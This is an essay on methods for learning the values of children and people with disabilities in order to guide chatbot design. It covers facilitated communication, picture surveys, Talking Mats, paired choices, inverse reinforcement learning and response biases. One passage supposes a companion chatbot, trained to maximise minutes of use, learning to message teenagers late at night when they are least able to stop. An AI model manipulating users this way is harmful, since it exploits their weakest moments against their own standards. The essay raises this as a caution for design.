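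Mistakes are a good starting point for children too, as they were when children corrected a talking toy that forgot its own name. A child could press a button to save a bad answer and discuss it with an interviewer later, so the interviewer would not need to invent an example. But the participants in this study were academics who could spend three hours discussing their values. A child or an adult with an intellectual disability would need more help to get from "that was mean" to a reason, and the helper would have more chances to supply the reason for them. As in the toy study, complaints also don't reveal values that the chatbot already respects.

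### When the helper writes the message

The clearest warning about helping people put their values into words comes from facilitated communication, in which a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person pointing to letters. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, a sympathetic account, explains that the facilitator was supposed to steady the person's movements, offer emotional support and gradually withdraw the physical help. Many people who had barely communicated before appeared to write full and thoughtful sentences.

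To find out who was writing, researchers controlled what each partner knew. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) studied nine facilitators and 12 people at an institution's autism programme, chosen because they seemed to be its most capable users of the technique. They showed each partner a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes a different one, and asked the disabled person to type what it was. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels described what the facilitator had seen. Also in 1993, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues prevented facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions. None of the 21 participants with autism showed unexpected literacy, even after 20 hours of training.

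Supporters of the technique objected that such tests were unnatural and made people anxious, and that some people have trouble finding an exact word on demand. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tried to meet these objections. They tested 11 children at two Finnish schools, including every regular user of the technique there. The children worked with familiar assistants and a speech therapist they knew, and the researchers accepted approximate answers. The researchers asked the facilitators to close their eyes, or held the pictures where the facilitators couldn't see them, instead of using a screen.

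| Child's task | What the facilitator saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | The same object | 88% |
| Name an object | Nothing | 2% |
| Name what is in a picture | Different pictures | 0% |
| Describe a picture | One loosely related word | 0% |
| Copy written words | The same words | 64% |
| Copy written words | Different words | 3% |

When the children saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit and their facilitators saw only the word "sleeps", several pairs wrote that a girl was sleeping. One added that she was in bed at night, but none mentioned a rabbit. When the child and facilitator had different words to copy, the facilitator's word appeared in about half of the answers. The researchers also turned the keyboard face down while the facilitators' eyes were closed, and most of the children kept tapping the blank side.

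Researchers attribute the typing to small movements that facilitators make without realising it, and facilitators are often surprised to learn that they produced the messages. Some of the Finnish children might have communicated better without a facilitator. One boy could write his name with a pen, but when his facilitator's eyes were closed, the typed version contained none of its letters.

In an informal conversation before the main tests, the same boy was asked why he didn't type with everyone. The typed answer included the words "I want to be sure that I will be understood right". No picture could show whether this value was his, though it sounds like one a researcher would hope to find. None of the children produced the right answer when asked for their birthdays, which they might know and a facilitator might not. This failure on checkable facts is a strong reason not to rely on the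 statements that nobody could check.

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, which represents speech therapists, calls facilitated communication discredited. Its 2018 position statement, *Facilitated Communication*, also links the technique to serious harm, including false accusations of sexual abuse. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities readopted its position against the technique in May 2026, in *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*. A month later, the National Autism Center (2026) warned that similar methods had returned under new names, such as Spelling to Communicate.

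The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, which autistic people run, disagrees. In *ASAN Response To ASHA Position Statements*, it objects that ASHA, the speech therapists' association, did not work with self-advocates, and fears that people will dismiss the words of anyone who uses these methods. Disabled people should have had more say in a policy about their communication, but that objection does not explain why the answers matched the facilitator's picture. ASHA says its position does not apply to people who type independently. The woman with cerebral palsy who selects words by looking at a screen is in a different position from the Finnish children, as long as nobody else influences her selection.

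The tests show that the facilitated sentences were not reliable evidence of what the Finnish children thought, but they don't show that the children had no views. Two of them could read and write short words without help, and most could point to the right picture when asked.

### Checking an AI interviewer

Even without moving anybody's hand, an AI interviewer could have a similar effect on the minority of users who find it difficult to object to what it writes. Suppose the woman with cerebral palsy selects "secret" and "Mum", and a language model expands this into "I don't want my mum to read my secrets." She may have meant that she tells her mother everything, but she may let the sentence stand if correcting it takes her several minutes.

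Researchers can reduce the interviewer's influence by hiding the expected answer. CrimeSolutions' *NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, a US government description, says the protocol strongly discourages interviewers from hinting at the response they expect. For an AI interviewer, this means leaving the developer's draft rules, the researcher's theory and other people's cards out of its instructions. The AI would still have expectations from its training about what a ten-year-old is likely to say, so researchers also need to test whether a child can express a view that differs from them.

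Researchers could adapt the test with different pictures. Each child would watch one of two short films in which a girl tells a chatbot a secret. In one film the chatbot tells her mother, and in the other it tells nobody. The AI interviewer would be told that the child had watched the film they had not seen. After the interview, someone who did not know which film the child had seen would read the AI's summary and say which film it described. If this reader could do no better than guess, the chance of getting at least nine out of ten right would be about 1%. A good result would show that the children could tell the AI something it did not expect. It would not prove that the AI had understood their values, but an interviewer that failed this test would be unlikely to understand them.

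Another check is to offer a wrong summary and see whether the person rejects it. Agreement is stronger evidence that a summary is accurate when the person readily rejects wrong ones. Suppose half of an AI's draft summaries are accurate, and children accept 90% of the accurate ones. If they also accept 60% of the wrong ones, an accepted summary is only 60% likely to be accurate. If they accept just 10% of the wrong ones, the figure rises to 90%.

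A wrong summary could also confuse a child or give her a new idea. The experiment with the false event suggests some precautions. The interviewer can let the child practise correcting obvious mistakes at the start, such as a wrong name for her pet, and save the wrong summary of her views until she has finished explaining them. Afterwards, the interviewer should explain that the summary was wrong on purpose.

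Researchers can also vary the interviewer. When a Finnish child repeated two of the picture tests with another facilitator a week later, every answer changed, and all were still wrong. Two studies that used the NICHD protocol found no significant difference between interviewers in how much the children reported. One was with autistic children (*Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval*), and the other included children with intellectual disabilities (*Narrative skill and testimonial accuracy in typically developing children*). For values, researchers would also need to compare what the children said.

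To test whether an AI interviewer's hints influence the values children express, researchers could randomly assign 200 children to two versions of the interviewer, one whose instructions hint at privacy and one whose instructions hint at safety. If privacy appeared in 70% of the summaries from the first version and 40% from the second, the difference in hints would account for about 30 percentage points. Two AI models might produce similar summaries only because they were trained on similar text, so a trained person should also interview at least some of the children.

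An AI interviewer's influence is recorded in the transcript, unlike a facilitator's unconscious movements, so a researcher can mark who first mentioned each idea in the summary. Suppose a ten-year-old says, "It wasn't a keeping secret, because he was hurting her", and the AI writes that she values "balancing confidentiality with protection from harm". The idea of protection from harm came from her, but the AI may have added the balancing, since she might think that no secret about somebody getting hurt is worth keeping. The interviewer could ask her about that, using her own phrase: "You said it wasn't a keeping secret. Tell me about a secret that is."

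## Pictures, choices and observed behaviour in place of words

Interviews require people to follow questions and answer them. Researchers have other methods for people who can't do this, or who find it exhausting. Some use pictures and a few spoken words, some offer a choice between two objects, and some involve only watching the person. More people can take part when a method needs less language, but researchers then have to infer more about what each choice means.

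### Sorting pictures of values

Picture surveys for children build on the work of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who found that adults in many countries organise their values in similar ways. He distinguished ten broad values and arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. People who care a lot about the welfare of others (benevolence and universalism) tend to care less about power and achievement. People who want independence and novelty (self-direction and stimulation) tend to care less about security, conformity and tradition. The tenth value, hedonism (pleasure), lies between stimulation and achievement.

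A seven-year-old could hardly say how important "conformity" is to her. *Assessing values at an early age* (Döring, Blauensteiner and colleagues, 2010) introduced a survey that uses 20 cartoons instead, two for each value, all showing the same character. In one conformity cartoon, the character waits at a red traffic light, with the caption "to obey the rules". In one security cartoon, the character wears a helmet to ride a bicycle.

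Children first pick the two pictures that matter most to them. By the end, they have sorted two as very important, four as important, eight as in between, four as unimportant and two as not at all important, so they can't call everything important. *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification* used pictures printed on stickers with 205 seven-year-olds and began with the question, "How would you like to be in your future life." This question directs children to think about the kind of person they hope to become rather than what they would enjoy that afternoon.

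In *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children*, Collins, Lee and colleagues (2017) replaced the cartoons with animated clips lasting three to five seconds, each with a spoken and written statement such as "I want to be the best". The 329 Australian children, aged 5 to 12, saw five clips at a time and dragged a smiling face to the clip most like them and a frowning face to the one least like them. They did this for 21 sets, in which each clip appeared five times and was shown with every other clip once.

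A clip's score is the number of smiling faces minus the number of frowning faces, divided by five. If a child gives "I want to be the best" four smiling faces and one frowning face, it scores 0.6. On average, children scored caring for people close to them highest, at 0.28, followed closely by caring for animals. They scored having power over other people lowest, at −0.47.

### How far children's values resemble adults'

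To test whether children's values fit Schwartz's circle, researchers draw a map of the pictures, placing two close together if children who rank one highly tend to rank the other highly too. They then compare the map with the circle. *The development of social values in childhood and early adolescence* (Murcia-Álvarez, Tendais and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on children aged 5 to 14, some of which used written questionnaires. Schwartz's four groups of values appeared in every sample tested for them. All ten values were in their expected places in only 43.5% of the studies that tested the full circle, but most of the misplaced values were in a neighbouring region.

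This is good evidence that children as a group understand the pictures roughly as adults intended, because random sorting would not produce the circle. The evidence about individual children is much weaker. In *A Multilingual App for Studying Children's Developing Values*, Maslamani, Daniel and colleagues had 400 children aged 5 to 12 sort two sets of ten pictures on a touchscreen, one set after the other. Each set had one picture for each value, and the app read the captions aloud in Arabic or Hebrew. If a child had a settled order of values and the pictures expressed them perfectly, the two rankings would match. The average correlation was only 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The pictures probably explain some of this mismatch, since a child may care about wearing a helmet but not about the example of security in the other set.

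Collins and colleagues reported much greater consistency. They called a child consistent if she chose the same clip as most like her at least three of the five times it appeared, and 87% of five-year-olds passed this test. But a child who placed the smiling face at random would have about a three in four chance of passing, because she would have a 6% chance of choosing any particular clip that often and there were 20 values to choose from. A stricter test, which requires four of the five times, is more informative. A child choosing at random would pass it about 13% of the time, but 40% of five-year-olds and 80% of 10- to 12-year-olds passed.

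The researchers also measured how well each child's scores fitted the circle. Random answers would give a fit of about 0.49. The median was 0.52 for five-year-olds and 0.67 for 12-year-olds, while an earlier study of adults found 0.61. The typical five-year-old therefore scored little better than chance, though many individual children did better. The youngest also needed 30 to 40 minutes, partly because they struggled with the computer mouse, and some seemed to lose interest.

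These surveys are therefore better suited to comparing groups of young children than to setting up a chatbot for an individual child. The groups need to be quite narrow, because children's priorities differ by age and community. In most samples of children up to 12, concern for others came first. From 13, independence, novelty and pleasure usually came first, although Murcia-Álvarez and colleagues found only six samples of that age. In the app study, tradition ranked first among Arabic-speaking children and ninth among Hebrew-speaking children. Many of the Arabic speakers attended one school in a conservative part of East Jerusalem, so this difference may not apply to all Arab children in Israel.

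Children can also understand a picture or caption differently from how adults intended. Maslamani and colleagues meant "learning about things that happened a long time ago" to represent tradition, but in a pilot study, children who liked it tended to like pictures about independence. They may have noticed the learning more than the past. The researchers changed the caption to "Hearing about what happened in the past", but Arabic speakers' responses to the picture still did not fit the expected pattern. The researchers also made separate versions of the other tradition picture, which shows someone praying, for Christian, Muslim, Druze and Jewish children. Döring reports in *Measuring children's values from around the world* that researchers have adapted the original survey for 14 countries.

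Schwartz's values are also too broad to settle how a chatbot should behave. Two children might both put the bicycle helmet among their most important pictures, but one might want a chatbot to tell her parents about a dangerous secret, while the other might feel safer if it never told anyone anything. The 20 values in the animated survey don't include privacy or honesty. A researcher could keep the format and make new clips in which a chatbot tells a teacher what the child said, admits it doesn't know something, or keeps talking when the child wants to stop. She would have to ask children what each clip meant to them, as Collins and colleagues did in focus groups. Their survey excluded children with cognitive disabilities, so its results don't show whether the clips would help a child with an intellectual disability.

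### Talking Mats

Researchers at the University of Stirling developed Talking Mats, which uses picture symbols in conversations with adults as well as children. The interviewer puts a scale at the top of a textured mat, usually made up of symbols for happy, not sure and unhappy. The interviewer then hands the person symbols for activities, such as reading or going for a walk, one at a time, and the person places each one under the part of the scale that matches how they feel about it. At the end, they go over the mat together, and the person can move anything that looks wrong.

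Murphy, Gray and Cox (2007), in *Communication and dementia*, compared Talking Mats with two kinds of conversation. They interviewed 31 people with dementia about their activities, relationships, surroundings and themselves. In the unstructured conversation, the researcher asked people to talk about each topic. In the structured one, she asked how they felt about one option at a time. The Talking Mats interview also covered one option at a time, but with symbols. This made the comparison fairly demanding, because splitting a large question into smaller ones could not by itself explain any advantage over the structured conversation.

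Three raters watched videos of the interviews and scored, each from 0 to 4, how well the participant understood, engaged and kept to the topic, and how well the researcher understood the participant. A total of 12 out of 16 counted as effective. People with early dementia reached this level with all three methods. Those with moderate dementia reached it only with Talking Mats, averaging 14.5. In late dementia, Talking Mats averaged 10.5, below the threshold but better than either kind of conversation. Scores in this group ranged from 5.3 to 14.9, so the method suited some people much better than others.

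The raters could see which method the interviewer was using, and one of them had conducted the interviews, so their expectations may have influenced the scores. They agreed on only 54% of scores before discussing them and 92% afterwards. Talking Mats also did better on a less subjective measure. A student recorded every ten seconds whether participants were attending to the interview, and they attended more with the mats. With the mats, participants' answers about daily activities also agreed more often with those of staff who knew them, though Murphy and colleagues could not check whether the staff were right.

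A more serious problem is that the researcher sometimes decided where the symbols went. People with early dementia mostly decided for themselves, as did 6 of the 11 with moderate dementia, but only one person in the late group showed any real ability to. For the others, the researcher chose a position based on what they said and how they behaved. She then went over the mat with them, but someone who couldn't direct the symbols might not object to a mistake either. The completed mat would look equally clear whoever had decided. As with facilitated communication, the message may partly be the helper's. Murphy and colleagues handled this well by recording who had decided, so readers can give less weight to the mats that the researcher mostly filled in.

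The team developed the original scoring method in earlier work with people with intellectual disabilities. It included a score for confidence, which they removed from the main measure for people with dementia because social skills can hide a person's difficulties. An interviewer could similarly mistake cheerful nodding at every symbol for understanding. For people who understand only a few symbols, the interviewer might begin with a topic such as animals to check whether they can use the scale. Murphy and colleagues did this with their participants, and removed the "not sure" symbol for four people with late dementia.

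Talking Mats could help the man in the earlier example, who changed his mind about whether a digital assistant should tell his daughter when he misses his tablets. The interviewer could give him separate symbols for a spoken reminder, a light on the pill box, a call to his daughter and a call to the nurse. He might put the reminder under "happy" and both calls under "unhappy", which would be more useful than a yes or no to "Should it tell someone?" If his daughter joined in, they could see on the mat where they disagreed. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Talking Mats help involve people with dementia and their carers in decision-making* summarises a later project with couples, in which people with dementia and their carers both felt more involved with the mats than in their usual conversations. But even if the man felt more involved, his daughter could still have the final say.

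### Choosing between objects

People with profound intellectual disabilities may not understand pictures, but staff can still learn what they like by offering them actual objects. In the 1980s, researchers offered one object at a time and recorded whether the person approached it. This worked poorly for people who approached everything. Fisher and colleagues (1992), in *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers*, offered two objects at once and gave the person only the one they approached first. Offering pairs showed more clearly which objects the person preferred.

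The assessor pairs every object with every other one, so six objects require 15 pairs, and ranks the objects by how often the person chooses each one. Under the clinical instructions in the Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Paired Stimulus Preference Assessment*, the assessor also records when the person avoids an object or does not respond. If the person makes no choice, the assessor offers the pair once more before moving on.

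Fisher and colleagues then tested the rankings by using the objects as rewards. If a man usually chooses a music box over a ball, he should do more of a simple task that earns him the music box than of one that earns him the ball. Rankings from pairs predicted this better than rankings from single objects. This check is valuable because someone might reach for the music box only because it is shiny or on the side of his stronger hand, but he would be less likely to keep working for it if he didn't want it.

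Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, used the same procedure to test preferences for ways of interacting with another person, a choice closer to deciding how a chatbot should behave. The participants were two autistic boys, aged 14 and 17, who could both speak. To find options, the researchers asked carers, watched videos of the boys with their carers, and noted what the boys requested when an adult seemed too busy to pay attention to them. They photographed an experimenter doing each thing and added a blank card that meant no interaction. When a boy touched a card, the experimenter immediately did what it showed for a few seconds.

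The older boy chose head rubs in 92% of the pairs that included them and eye contact in 22%. He never chose the blank card. The researchers then used each boy's highest- and lowest-ranked interactions as rewards. The boys learned tasks more efficiently with their favourites, but the low-ranked interactions also worked when nothing better was available. Coming last therefore did not mean a boy disliked an interaction, just as a low score does not mean a chatbot's answer is bad. The blank card partly solves this problem by showing whether a person prefers an option to nothing.

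The two kinds of comparison look alike, but they differ in several ways:

| | Paired objects or interactions | Pairs of chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the person compares | Things they can see, touch or recognise from experience | Texts they have to read and judge |
| What follows a choice | They get what they chose | Usually the next pair |
| If they want neither | The assessor can record avoidance or no response | Many tasks still require a choice |
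| How researchers check the ranking | They see whether the person will work for the top choice | They see whether it predicts other choices |

PRISM was closer to the first kind than most preference data, because participants continued their conversation with the model they had rated highest. With a man who does not speak or read, a researcher could go further by offering him two tablets, one with an assistant that talks as soon as he touches it and one with an assistant that waits, and letting him use whichever he reaches for. She could add a switched-off tablet to serve as the blank card. After enough of these paired choices, she could make one assistant available only if he pressed a switch several times, and see whether he kept pressing.

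Paired choices work best when the person experiences the difference within seconds, such as a change in voice or pace, or an interruption. They would reveal little about privacy, because an assistant that sends recordings to the person's family feels the same to use as one that doesn't, and the consequences may not appear for weeks.

The procedure also fails for some people with profound multiple disabilities. In 13 published studies of this group, assessments did not always identify things that worked as rewards. Some people rarely reach for things or push them away, so the assessor must rely on more passive signs of interest. One child assessed this way pressed a switch more for high-ranked activities than for low-ranked ones, but for another child the ranking made almost no difference. The second child may have liked all the activities about equally, or the adults may have misread the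 signs.

### Watching what young children do

Observation shows what people do with everything around them, whereas a choice between two objects is limited to what adults offer. One well-known method for very young children is the Mosaic approach, which Alison Clark and Peter Moss developed in English nurseries around 2000, mainly with three- and four-year-olds. Adults watch the children, give them cameras, let them lead tours of the nursery and help them make maps from their photographs and drawings. They also hold short interviews with children who can talk, and ask parents and staff for their views. Everyone, including the children, then discusses the material.

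Using several methods helps adults notice when they have misunderstood a child. For example, a three-year-old may spend most of her time beside the nursery's talking toy just because she wants a comfortable place to sit. An observer who only counted how often she was near the toy could wrongly conclude that she loves it. Adults could notice the mistake if she photographs the cushions next to the toy, leads an adult to them on her tour and leaves the toy off her map.

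The method produces few numbers and takes a lot of adult time. It also depends on adults to interpret the material, particularly for babies, who cannot take photographs or discuss them. Still, its tours and photographs would suit research on technology that young children already have at home. A child could show an adult where the smart speaker is, what she does with it and which rooms she thinks it can hear.

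### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists have tried to automate part of what an observer does. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system uses records of a person's behaviour to estimate the rewards that would explain it, meaning how much each outcome is worth to that person. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies the rewards and the system learns how to behave.

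People make mistakes, so the calculation has to allow for choices that do not match what they value. A common rule is that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward). To turn this into an actual probability, the system divides by the total for all the options:

P(A) = exp(β × R(A)) / [exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B)) + …]

R is the reward from an option, and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. They choose at random if β is 0 and almost always choose the best option if it is very large. With two options and a β of 1, the formula is the same one that reward models use to compare chatbot answers.

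Suppose a girl can choose between a story app and a quiz app, and picks stories 73% of the time. The formula can explain this in several ways:

| Explanation | β | Reward from stories | Reward from quizzes | Chance of picking stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers stories and is fairly reliable | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| She prefers stories by half as much but is twice as reliable | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% |
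| She prefers quizzes but tends to pick what she values less | −1 | −2 | −1 | 73% |

In every row, β times the difference in rewards is 1, and only this product affects the prediction. Doubling β and halving the rewards therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, as does reversing both signs. Watching her make a thousand more choices between the two apps would not show which of the three explanations is right, because all three would predict those choices equally well.

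In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) regard rescaling as harmless for one person because it doesn't change which option she prefers. Rescaling matters more when a developer combines several people's choices, because errors can make a strong preference look weak. If a woman selects words with an eye-tracker that often picks the wrong symbol, the developer could estimate her β separately by asking her to select things with a known answer, such as her own name. Similarly, Newman and colleagues checked that both boys could match spoken actions to photographs before asking them to choose. But the estimate of β only helps if the woman is as reliable when choosing an assistant as when choosing her name.

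Reversing the signs is a much bigger problem, because it turns everything a person wants into something she wants to avoid. It is one case of a more general difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of rewards, some way of making decisions would lead a person with those rewards to behave that way. Their proof uses a person who would act in exactly the same way whatever she valued, so her behaviour is compatible with every possible set of values. Collecting more data would not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

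Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The reversed explanation, that a girl enjoys making herself miserable, is almost as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that she values nothing and just happens to act this way. To reject these explanations, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which do not come from the behaviour itself. Examples are that people usually try to get what they want, or that a crying child is unhappy. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions.

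Most of these assumptions are too reasonable to need defending, such as that the man pressing a switch for the music box likes music. They become more doubtful when someone behaves unusually and can't explain why. In the dementia study, a woman who had been a tailor kept repeating the movements of sewing a hem during an interview. Murphy and colleagues counted this as perseveration, a symptom in which people repeat words or actions that no longer seem relevant. It may have been only that, but another observer might have thought that sewing still mattered to her and offered her some cloth. Watching her hands for longer would not settle who was right, though her reaction to the cloth might help.

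Developers therefore need to state what they have assumed about a person's mistakes. The usual rule treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. If someone with dementia forgets that an assistant can play music, he won't ask for it, and a system that uses the rule will infer that he places little value on music. A carer could test whether forgetting was the reason by reminding him on some days and not on others.

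### What people go for and what they endorse

Even if researchers correctly infer what attracts a person, she may not approve of it. Suppose a 14-year-old uses two versions of a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. She spends two hours an evening with the first version and one hour with the second. A system trained on minutes of use would rate the first as more valuable to her. But perhaps the first version ends every reply with a question and she finds it rude not to answer, and the next morning she might say she wishes she had gone to bed.

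She may also spend that time with the chatbot because nothing better is available. The boys in Newman's study worked for interactions they ranked low when their favourites weren't available, and a teenager may talk to a chatbot every evening because none of her friends are online. A researcher could compare evenings when friends are available with evenings when they are not. If she stops using the chatbot whenever a friend calls, the two hours reflect a lack of other company more than how much she values the chatbot.

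To find out what the child endorses, the researcher could let her choose in advance. In the morning, she could set a limit for the evening or pick the version that stops asking questions after half an hour. If she regularly tried to get round her own limit, the limit would not automatically be the better guide to what she endorses. She may set a strict limit because she thinks adults expect it, and then enjoy a conversation that does her good. The researcher would have to ask her about both the limit and her attempts to get round it.

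The difference is especially important for a chatbot that learns from behaviour, because it can change that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. A companion chatbot trained to maximise the minutes people spend with it might learn to send messages late at night, when a tired teenager is least likely to put her phone down. Each reply would then count as further evidence that she wanted the messages.

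People with profound disabilities may be unable to set a limit in the morning on what they do that evening, or to explain it the next day. If a woman who does not speak keeps reaching for a talking companion, researchers can find out whether she prefers it to a music box, whether she still reaches for it when her sister is in the room, and whether she seems calm or agitated afterwards. They can use these observations to give her better evenings, but not to learn whether she would approve of the habit if she could think it over.

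## Answers that do not reflect a settled view

A person can give a clear answer in words, with a picture or by reaching for something, and still have no view on the question. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Other people form a view only while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Some respondents also have a habit of saying yes, picking the option they heard last or giving everything top marks. In children, these habits depend heavily on age and on how an adult asks the question.

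### Saying yes, and repeating the last option

*Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (Fritzley and Lee, 2003) reports four experiments with children aged 2 to 5. The children were asked both comprehensible and incomprehensible yes-or-no questions about familiar and unfamiliar objects. Two-year-olds tended to say yes to everything, and results for three-year-olds were mixed. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias when they could understand the question, but tended to say no when they couldn't.

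A ten-year-old is therefore unlikely to say yes to a question about chatbots out of habit. The tendency to say no may cause more trouble in research on AI, because many of the questions are hard to follow. If a researcher asks five-year-olds whether a robot may "retain their data", many may say no without understanding the question, and she may take their answers as evidence that young children care about privacy.

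Other studies have found different patterns. *Young children's response tendencies toward yes-no questions concerning actions* describes a study in which 3- to 5-year-olds tended to say yes in simulated forensic interviews, a similar study in which 2- to 5-year-olds tended to say no, and a third that found no clear bias between ages 3 and 7. The subject of the questions may explain some of this. Okanda and Itakura asked about objects, as Fritzley and Lee had, and also found a yes bias in younger children but not in older ones. The bias lasted a little longer in their Asian samples, where some four-year-olds still showed it. *Interviewing preschoolers* (Mehrani and Peterson, 2017) mentions Hungarian four-year-olds who often said no to questions about unfamiliar objects, and children who tended to say no to questions about an injury they had suffered, particularly when they were unsure. A researcher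 therefore has to measure the bias with her own questions instead of subtracting a standard figure for the child's age.

Offering two options instead of a yes or no can help. Peterson and Grant (2001) found that preschoolers leaned towards yes on yes-or-no questions but chose each option equally often when given two. Much younger children, however, may favour whichever option comes second. In *Cake or broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) asked 24 two-year-olds to make choices for a toy bear, such as whether he should take a lunchbox or a backpack to school. Later they asked the same questions about another bear, with the options reversed. When the children answered aloud, they named the second option 85% of the time. A child who wanted the backpack for both bears would have named the second option for only one of them. So if the children answered every question aloud, they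 made the same choice for both bears in at most 30% of the pairs of questions.

When the children pointed at pictures, they chose the second option only 52% of the time. Children pointing at random would also choose it about half the time, so this apparent improvement may not mean that their answers reflected real preferences. The researchers showed the pictures only when a child had not answered aloud, so the children may also have found these questions the hardest.

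In recorded conversations with parents, children's bias toward the last option had gone by the age of three. But when Sumner and colleagues asked three- and four-year-olds to choose between invented names for toys, the bias was stronger for longer names. They suggest that children repeat the last option because it is the one they still remember. Two 50-word chatbot replies are much harder to remember than two names, so even an older child who hears them read aloud may mainly judge the second.

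### Top marks

Many researchers ask children to rate things on the Smileyometer, a row of five faces that runs from "awful" to "brilliant". In a 2006 study by Read and MacFarlane, 47 children aged 7 to 9 and 26 aged 12 or 13 used it to rate a set of online games. More than 40% of the younger children gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of the older ones. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews this study and two decades of other work with the scale, in which younger children usually give higher marks.

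High marks can be sincere, since adults try to give children things they will enjoy. In another of Read's studies, six- and seven-year-olds gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to the product adults expected them to like most, and about 3.5 to each of the other two. Even three- and four-year-olds don't rate everything as brilliant. Read and Horton asked children at two British preschools to rate learning activities before and after trying them, and the scores averaged about 4. The children gave top marks both before and after an activity three to ten times as often as they would have by choosing faces at random. But the adults often marked the sheet for a child who pointed, and one adult doubted that the children understood the scale.

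A child who gives the first chatbot five out of five also cannot give a better one a higher score. Letting her try both before she rates either would help. In one robot study, researchers first had children practise on questions about ice cream, broccoli and stubbing a toe, which gave them a reason to use the whole scale. A child who gives stubbing a toe the top rating probably needs a different method.

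### Being asked twice

The psychologists Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck, who reviewed research on child witnesses in the 1990s, warned that young children may change an answer when an adult repeats the question. The change does not necessarily mean that they had no idea in the first place, because they may take the repeated question as a sign that their answer was wrong. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* tested this explanation. Preschoolers learned that an experimenter tended to respond positively to people's guesses, and then guessed which of two cups hid a sticker. When the experimenter knew where the sticker was, even a neutral follow-up question could lead the children to switch.

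BOLD's *Children's shifting responses are more than what they seem*, an account by one of the researchers, explains why switching can be rational. Suppose a child is 60% sure that the sticker is under the left cup. The adult knows the answer and usually says "correct" to a right guess, so the adult asks "Is that your guess?" after only 20% of right guesses but 60% of wrong ones. Once the child hears the question, the chance that her guess was right drops from 60% to 33%, and she should switch. If the adult doesn't know where the sticker is, the child learns nothing from the question and should stay with her guess.

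When an interviewer asks a child again whether a chatbot should keep a secret, the child may assume that adults know the right answer and that her first answer was wrong. If she then changes her answer, she may be guessing what the adult believes, so the change is weak evidence that she had no view of her own.

### Agreeing with robots

Children may also go along with a machine's answers. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people hear others say which of three lines is as long as a fourth, then give their own answer. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all give the same wrong answer. Vollmer and colleagues had 21 children aged 7 to 9 do the task alone and 22 do it beside three small humanoid robots, which answered first.

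The children with robots made more mistakes than the other children in the 12 rounds when the robots were wrong, but not in the other six. Of their mistakes in those 12 rounds, 74% matched the robots' answer. Because each round had two wrong lines, random mistakes would have matched about half the time. The researchers also tested 60 adults. Those who sat with robots did about as well as those who were alone, but those who sat with three people giving wrong answers did worse.

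The experiment didn't group children with other children, so it can't show whether robots influence them more or less than classmates do. Vollmer and colleagues also accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. Either way, a robot is a poor choice of interviewer for a study of how robots should behave. The children could see which line was right, but they couldn't check an answer about values in the same way, so a robot's opinion might influence them even more, although the experiment didn't test this. Asch's participants resisted the group more when they wrote their answers privately, so it may help to let a child stamp or post her answer before any person or machine gives theirs.

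### Yes-saying among people with intellectual disabilities

"When in doubt say yes", a 1981 study by Carol Sigelman and colleagues, found that many people with intellectual disabilities agreed with both of two opposite questions when interviewed. This tendency, called acquiescence, became a common reason to doubt what people with intellectual disabilities said about their own lives, or to ask someone else instead.

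Researchers often attribute a tendency to say yes to submissiveness or a wish to please. Finlay and Lyons argued in 2002 that there was little evidence for this. People may also say yes because the sentence is too complicated, because it asks for a difficult judgement such as how often something happens, or because they are unsure what the interviewer wants. Researchers who analysed the interview conversations have added that interviewers can cause contradictions, for example by treating a sensible first answer as a mistake and asking again.

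Why someone says yes affects what a researcher should do. Suppose a man says yes to both "Does the assistant talk too much?" and "Does the assistant talk too little?" If acquiescence is part of his character, neither answer is good evidence of his view. But he may mean that it talks too much during television programmes and goes silent when he is lost, which a follow-up question about each answer would reveal. There is much less evidence on disabled children, and a review, *Children's answering of yes/no questions*, found relatively little research on those with developmental delay.

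### Correcting for a yes bias

Researchers can estimate a yes bias by asking about both sides of a question. Suppose 85% of a group of young children say yes to "Should the robot tell a teacher you are sad?" and 65% of them also say yes to the opposite, "Should the robot keep it to itself when you are sad?" The overlap suggests a yes bias, because children can't have both at once, though some may want different things at different times.

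The formula that connects choices to worth needs only one extra term. Let u be how much more the children value telling than keeping quiet, and b their bias towards yes:

P(yes to telling) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + b)))

P(yes to keeping quiet) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−u + b)))

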